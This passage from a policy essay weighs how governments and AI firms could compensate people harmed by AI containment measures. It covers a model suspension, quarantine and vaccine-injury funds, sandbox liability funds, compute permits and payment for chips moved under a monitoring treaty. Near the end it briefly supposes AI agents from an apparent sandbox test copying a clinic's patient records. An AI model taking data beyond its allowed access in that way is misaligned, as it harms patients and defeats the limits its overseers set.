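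Collecting the tax in the customer's country would help foreign firms. A company in Leeds with the same bills as the one in Ohio could hardly expect money from the US government, but Britain could compensate it from a surcharge on British use of American models. The proposal's exemption for sales between businesses would have to change. Irwin and colleagues include it to avoid discouraging investment, but it would leave consumers paying for a fund that mostly compensates companies.

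### Payments for quarantine and vaccine injuries

Governments already compensate some people for losses from public health measures, though seldom in full. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, Ontario passed a law giving quarantined workers unpaid leave and the right to return to their jobs, and set up a programme of financial help. A later federal programme paid quarantined workers CAD 400 a week if they were full-time and CAD 200 if they were part-time, up to a total of CAD 6,000, according to Holm.

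At CAD 400 a week, a full-time worker would have needed 15 weeks of quarantine to reach the limit, so the weekly rate mattered far more than the limit. In a two-week quarantine, somebody who normally earned CAD 1,000 a week would have lost CAD 2,000 in wages and received CAD 800, while somebody who earned CAD 400 a week would have had all their lost wages replaced. Flat payments therefore protect low earners best, and they are cheap to run because officials only have to check whether a person worked full time.

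Ontario's job protection cost the government very little and may have been worth more to many workers than the weekly payment. Containment policy could copy it by requiring developers to restore suspended customers' access on their old terms. Fable 5 subscribers had no such protection, and when the model came back in July, Anthropic capped their use of it at half the weekly limit.

South Korea's scheme covered more kinds of loss. During a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another respiratory disease, the government gave people in quarantine food and basic supplies, and later paid them for lost income according to family size. It also paid the funeral costs of people who had died. That July the country changed its law to provide compensation for people in quarantine, bereaved families and the hospitals that had treated patients. The payments to hospitals are a useful precedent for paying open-source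 maintainers, who also do extra work to protect others. But the government set the amounts during the outbreak, after it found that people in quarantine were losing income and jobs, and it had no time for public discussion.

A compensation law can also fail to settle who pays in the next emergency. Most Australian states had compensation schemes for isolation or quarantine before SARS, yet in 2020 most of them began charging travellers for their hotel quarantine.

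Vaccine-injury funds deal with a small number of very large losses. Britain pays at most £120,000, which Holm considers far less than a court would award for the same injury in a negligence case. Claimants don't have to prove negligence, but they must show that the vaccine caused the injury and that they are disabled enough to qualify. In one English case, a boy developed severe narcolepsy after a flu vaccination. The government accepted that he would be disabled enough once he had to live independently, but refused to pay because he was still at school and living with his parents. The Court of Appeal ruled against the government in 2017.

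The United States set up its vaccine injury fund in 1986 because manufacturers were leaving the market. Tran recounts that lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had left only one American producer by 1984. The fund gets its money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Everyone who is vaccinated, or their insurer, therefore contributes a little towards compensating the few who are injured, and the money doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress.

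Many countries were slow to compensate people for vaccine injuries. Holm cites a count of 62 countries with compulsory vaccination, of which only seven, all rich, compensated injuries without proof of fault. With the COVID-19 pandemic, the number of countries with a no-fault scheme for vaccine injuries rose from 28 in December 2019 to more than 130 two years later. Governments can evidently create such schemes quickly when they want people to accept a new product.

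### A state fund for regulatory sandboxes

Tran wants governments to create a similar fund for people harmed by products that firms test in AI regulatory sandboxes. Existing schemes leave almost all the liability with the firms. The European Union's AI Act makes firms fully liable for damage to third parties and does not say whether the government might share the cost. Utah's scheme expressly rules out any liability for the state.

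The relaxed rules in regulatory sandboxes can make it harder for victims to win in court. Victims often prove negligence by showing that a firm broke a safety rule, but a firm in a sandbox may have had permission to ignore that rule.

Suppose a start-up tests a credit-scoring tool in a British regulatory sandbox. The tool wrongly refuses loans to 200 people, who lose £1,500 each, or £300,000 in total. If the start-up has only £100,000, the victims can recover at most a third of their losses, and only after proving fault. Under Tran's plan, a public fund could pay the full £300,000 once they showed that the tool had caused the refusals.

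The strongest argument for using public money is that the government helped to create the risk. It chose which firms could take part, relaxed the rules and supervised the tests because it expected the public to benefit. Tran also expects the fund to help small firms that could not survive a large claim, especially in poorer countries, and to increase public trust. Firms might report problems more openly if they feared lawsuits less, and regulators could use the record of claims to spot dangerous kinds of test.

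One weakness in the comparison with vaccines is that vaccine makers had already left the market when the United States acted, whereas Tran accepts that liability rules have not yet been shown to hold back AI innovation. Claimants to a no-fault fund would also still need to prove causation. A human clerk might have refused some of the 200 applicants a loan too, and an opaque model makes it hard to tell which ones. Other harms that Tran lists, such as disinformation and loss of trust in the news, have no obvious claimants for a fund to compensate.

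Tran leaves the size of payments and the details of the fund to each country. Whether firms must repay the fund matters a lot for safety. If the fund paid the £300,000 and the start-up owed nothing, the start-up would have less reason to test its tool carefully. The government could reclaim the money from careless firms, up to what they could afford, and bear the loss itself when nobody was at fault.

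The fund would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI's test took place in a private technical sandbox that no government had approved. It also would not cover firms that lose access to a model. But Tran's argument about the government's role applies even more strongly to the order of June 2026, because the government ordered the measure that caused the losses, whereas in a regulatory sandbox it only permits a firm to take a risk.

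### Selling permits for computing power

A government that limits computing power could sell the right to use the amount it still allows. Under Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China eventually pause AI development, countries would cap how many AI chips and robots companies can build. Governments would auction permits that companies could trade, and pay the proceeds to the public in equal shares as a "Citizen's Dividend".

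*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) shows that this permit scheme is equivalent to taxing chips and robots and giving everyone a basic income. The income would rise with the value of the permits, so it would keep up with a growing economy better than a fixed sum. The charge would also be harder to evade than a profit tax, because companies would have to pay it before building anything. However, a small group would still own the chips and robots.

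The dividend would be tiny at today's scale. If the United States sold permits for one million new chips a year at $5,000 each, it would raise $5 billion, or about $15 for each American. Plan A assumes a much larger AI economy. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, partly because of the dividend. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37 in this scenario, so most families would need another source of income.

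An equal dividend is a poor way to compensate the people who lose most from a restriction. A start-up that needs 1,000 chips would pay $5 million for permits, while its 20 employees would receive $300 in total. The dividend is better suited to losses that nearly everyone shares, such as slower improvement in ordinary services, but it would still pay a healthy 20-year-old as much as a cancer patient who might have needed the delayed technology.

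The government could help smaller users by giving them some permits free instead of auctioning every permit. A university could use its permits or sell those it didn't need. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a trading scheme meant to reward efficient use of computing and improve access for academics and smaller companies, which rising computing costs have pushed aside. However, companies that expect free permits in proportion to their size will try to look bigger before the scheme begins.

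### Paying the owners of chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, into monitored sites. The article that requires this contains no provision for paying the owners. Earlier arms treaties offer little guidance, because the warships and missiles they limited belonged to governments, while most AI chips belong to companies and universities.

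Owners might keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, in private hands, as long as inspectors could monitor it. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to another building but could still use it over the internet. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, since many companies already rent computing this way.

Their notes suggest that the United States could carry out the move under its power to take private property for public purposes, which would require it to pay appropriate compensation. An appendix adds that governments could buy chips outright, subsidise electricity for owners who move them, and buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them. Payment would be most useful for finding small clusters, which satellites and electricity records cannot reveal.

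A university with 24 H100 chips would have paid about $750,000 for them at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Running them all year at 700 watts apiece and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $14,700, so free electricity would be worth about 2% of the purchase price each year. That might cover the inconvenience of a move, but it would be far less than the cost of replacing the chips if the government later shut them down.

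*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tax incentives or help with infrastructure for academic institutions, start-ups and other small owners that move their chips to large data centres. Many universities pay no tax on their income, and start-ups without profits owe little, so a tax break could be worth nothing to them. Free space in the data centre would help them more.

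Under American law, the government has to pay for a university's chips if it takes them. If it leaves the chips in place but forbids training, a court could treat the university like Peter Mugler, who kept his brewery but could no longer brew, and award nothing. A university that bought the chips to train models might lose almost as much from the ban as from a seizure. The domestic law implementing a treaty could cover both cases by paying for the fall in the chips' value, whether the government takes them or the university keeps them.

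Deciding whether to pay for illegal chips is harder. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Buying back 100,000 at $31,000 each would cost $3.1 billion. A government might not want to reward smugglers, but it would probably get more chips by offering half price and a promise not to prosecute than by offering nothing. It should limit the offer to chips that were already in the country before the announcement, or smugglers would bring in more to sell.

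### How full compensation can reward bad investments

Economists worry that people will take too many risks if they know someone else will cover their losses, a problem called moral hazard. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro applied this to land in *The Taking of Land* (1984). An owner who expects full payment if the government takes a site has no reason to hold back from building on it. Louis Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) extended the argument to legal changes in general.

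Suppose a developer can invest 100 in a model that will return 108, or nothing if the government bans it. If there is a 10% chance of a ban, the investment returns 0.9 × 108, or 97.2, on average. That is less than it costs, so the developer should not make it. If the government promises to repay the full 100 after a ban, the average return rises by 10 to 107.2. The developer then invests, although the promise has only moved the loss to taxpayers and created no new value.

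A smaller promise can prevent this:

| Payment after a ban | Average value to the developer | Does it invest? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 97.2 | No |
| 25 | 99.7 | No |
| 50 | 102.2 | Yes |
| 100 | 107.2 | Yes |

Any payment below 28 leads to the right decision in this case. But a government can't set a different rate for every project, and a rate low enough to stop all bad investments may leave some innocent people with most of their losses.

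Full compensation also gives the developer less reason to make its model safe. Suppose the developer could spend another 2 on safety and cut the chance of a ban from 10% to 5%. Without compensation, the model would then be worth 102.6 on average, or 100.6 after paying for the safety work, so the project becomes worthwhile. With full compensation, the project would be worth 105.6 to the developer after paying for the safety work and 107.2 without it, so the developer would skip the work.

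The simplest answer is to pay developers nothing when a government bans their model because of a danger they created. Developers are best placed to see the danger and reduce it. The company in Ohio would keep its claim, because it had no control over Fable 5's safeguards.

The company could still be careless by relying on one model with no backup. Paying 80% of its $7,000 loss would leave it to cover the other $1,400, which gives it some reason to prepare. A flat $400 a day works better because the company gets the same amount whether or not it has a backup. If a backup would reduce its loss by $6,000, the company would keep the whole saving.

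Kaplow thought people could often protect themselves against changes in the law by buying private insurance, as they do against fire. An insurer could charge less to a company with a tested backup, which would encourage preparation. But a suspension like the one in June affects all of a model's customers on the same day. An insurer that had sold 20,000 policies might face 20,000 claims at once, so it would need large reserves or a government guarantee.

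Moral hazard can affect governments too. Suppose an order would prevent $50 million of damage but cost businesses $80 million. A government may issue it anyway unless it has to compensate them. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro recognised that compensation can be useful if officials otherwise ignore costs outside their own budget. But compensation can also deter worthwhile orders. If much of the benefit goes to people abroad, a government facing an $80 million bill may refuse an order that would prevent $500 million of damage worldwide. International cost-sharing would help in that case.

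### When an offer of money reduces support

Offering compensation may also make people less willing to accept a burden. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, describes a 1993 survey that asked people in central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear-waste site in their community. At first, 50.8% said yes. Support fell to 24.6% when the interviewers added that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate all the residents, and raising the offer changed almost nobody's mind.

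Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many people had been willing to accept the site out of civic duty, and that offering money weakened this motive. The offer might also have looked like a bribe, or a sign that the site was more dangerous than officials had admitted, though few people told interviewers they linked the payment to the danger.

The survey result did not settle what people would do in a real decision. Wolfenschiessen, the village chosen for the site, later voted in favour with compensation on offer, but voters in the wider canton rejected the project in 1995 and 2002. An amount that villagers have negotiated over many months may seem quite different from one that an interviewer mentions during a survey.

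Later experiments tested the same idea, with mixed results. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered people in Gothenburg about $7 to become blood donors. Among women, the share willing to donate fell from 52% to 30%, but it recovered when they could give the money to charity. Among men, the payment made no clear difference. In *Monetary Incentives Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations* (2021), Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues offered Swedes about $24 to get vaccinated. The vaccination rate rose by 4.2 percentage points from 71.6%.

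These differences make sense if payment does the most harm when people see an act mainly as a gift to others. A vaccine also protects the person who gets it, so there is less generosity for payment to displace. A security researcher who reports a way around a model's filters may be more like a blood donor, and might prefer public credit or a donation to charity to being paid.

The Swiss result matters much less for compulsory measures. Anthropic's customers did not agree to the suspension in June, so an offer of money could not have made them withdraw consent. The result matters more for a town that can refuse a data centre. The town's leaders could ask residents what would repair the harm before naming a sum. Residents might prefer quieter cooling equipment or a guarantee about their electricity bills to a yearly cheque.

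### What it costs to check claims

Each payment requires staff time, which leaves less money for compensation. If an official needed three hours at $100 an hour to check each of 20,000 claims, the work would cost $6 million, or about 4% of the $140 million that the claimants received.

Compensation for losses too small to be worth checking should not require claims. After the June suspension, for example, Anthropic could have automatically extended every affected subscription by the number of days the model was unavailable. A public fund could set a minimum claim of $1,000, pay flat rates above it, and check in detail only the claims of companies that wanted more.

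A compensation scheme that is cheap to run can still be unfair if it requires evidence that some claimants don't have. A large company has accountants who can document every hour spent replacing a model, while a freelancer's only record may be an angry email from a client. If the fund accepts only invoices, almost all the money will go to the large company. Flat rates also help with this problem, because claimants only need to show that they used the model.

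### Whether payment exploits people who need the money

A payment of $5,000 a year may persuade a poor household, but not a rich one, to live beside a guarded data centre. If developers looked only for the residents who would accept the least compensation, most such sites would end up in poor towns, and everyone involved could say that the residents had agreed.

If the data centre came anyway, banning the payments would leave these residents with the noise and the risk but no money. The government would do better to choose suitable sites on safety and engineering grounds before discussing compensation, and then to pay the same amount wherever the site was built. The developer would then save nothing on compensation by choosing a poor town over a rich one.

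The way a scheme measures losses can also favour the rich. If it replaces lost income, a lawyer on $4,000 a week gets ten times as much as a cleaner on $400 for the same two weeks. South Korea avoided this by basing payments on family size, though this may have left some high earners with large losses.

People who need money quickly may also sign away claims that turn out to be worth far more. Some vaccine-injury funds bar applicants from suing, while others let them do both. The Marshall Islands gave up all further claims over American nuclear tests before a tribunal had assessed the damage. A containment fund could prevent this by treating its first payment as an advance. If OpenAI's agents had copied a clinic's records, for example, the clinic could take $5,000 for urgent repairs and still claim more when it learned a year later that criminals had sold its patients' data.
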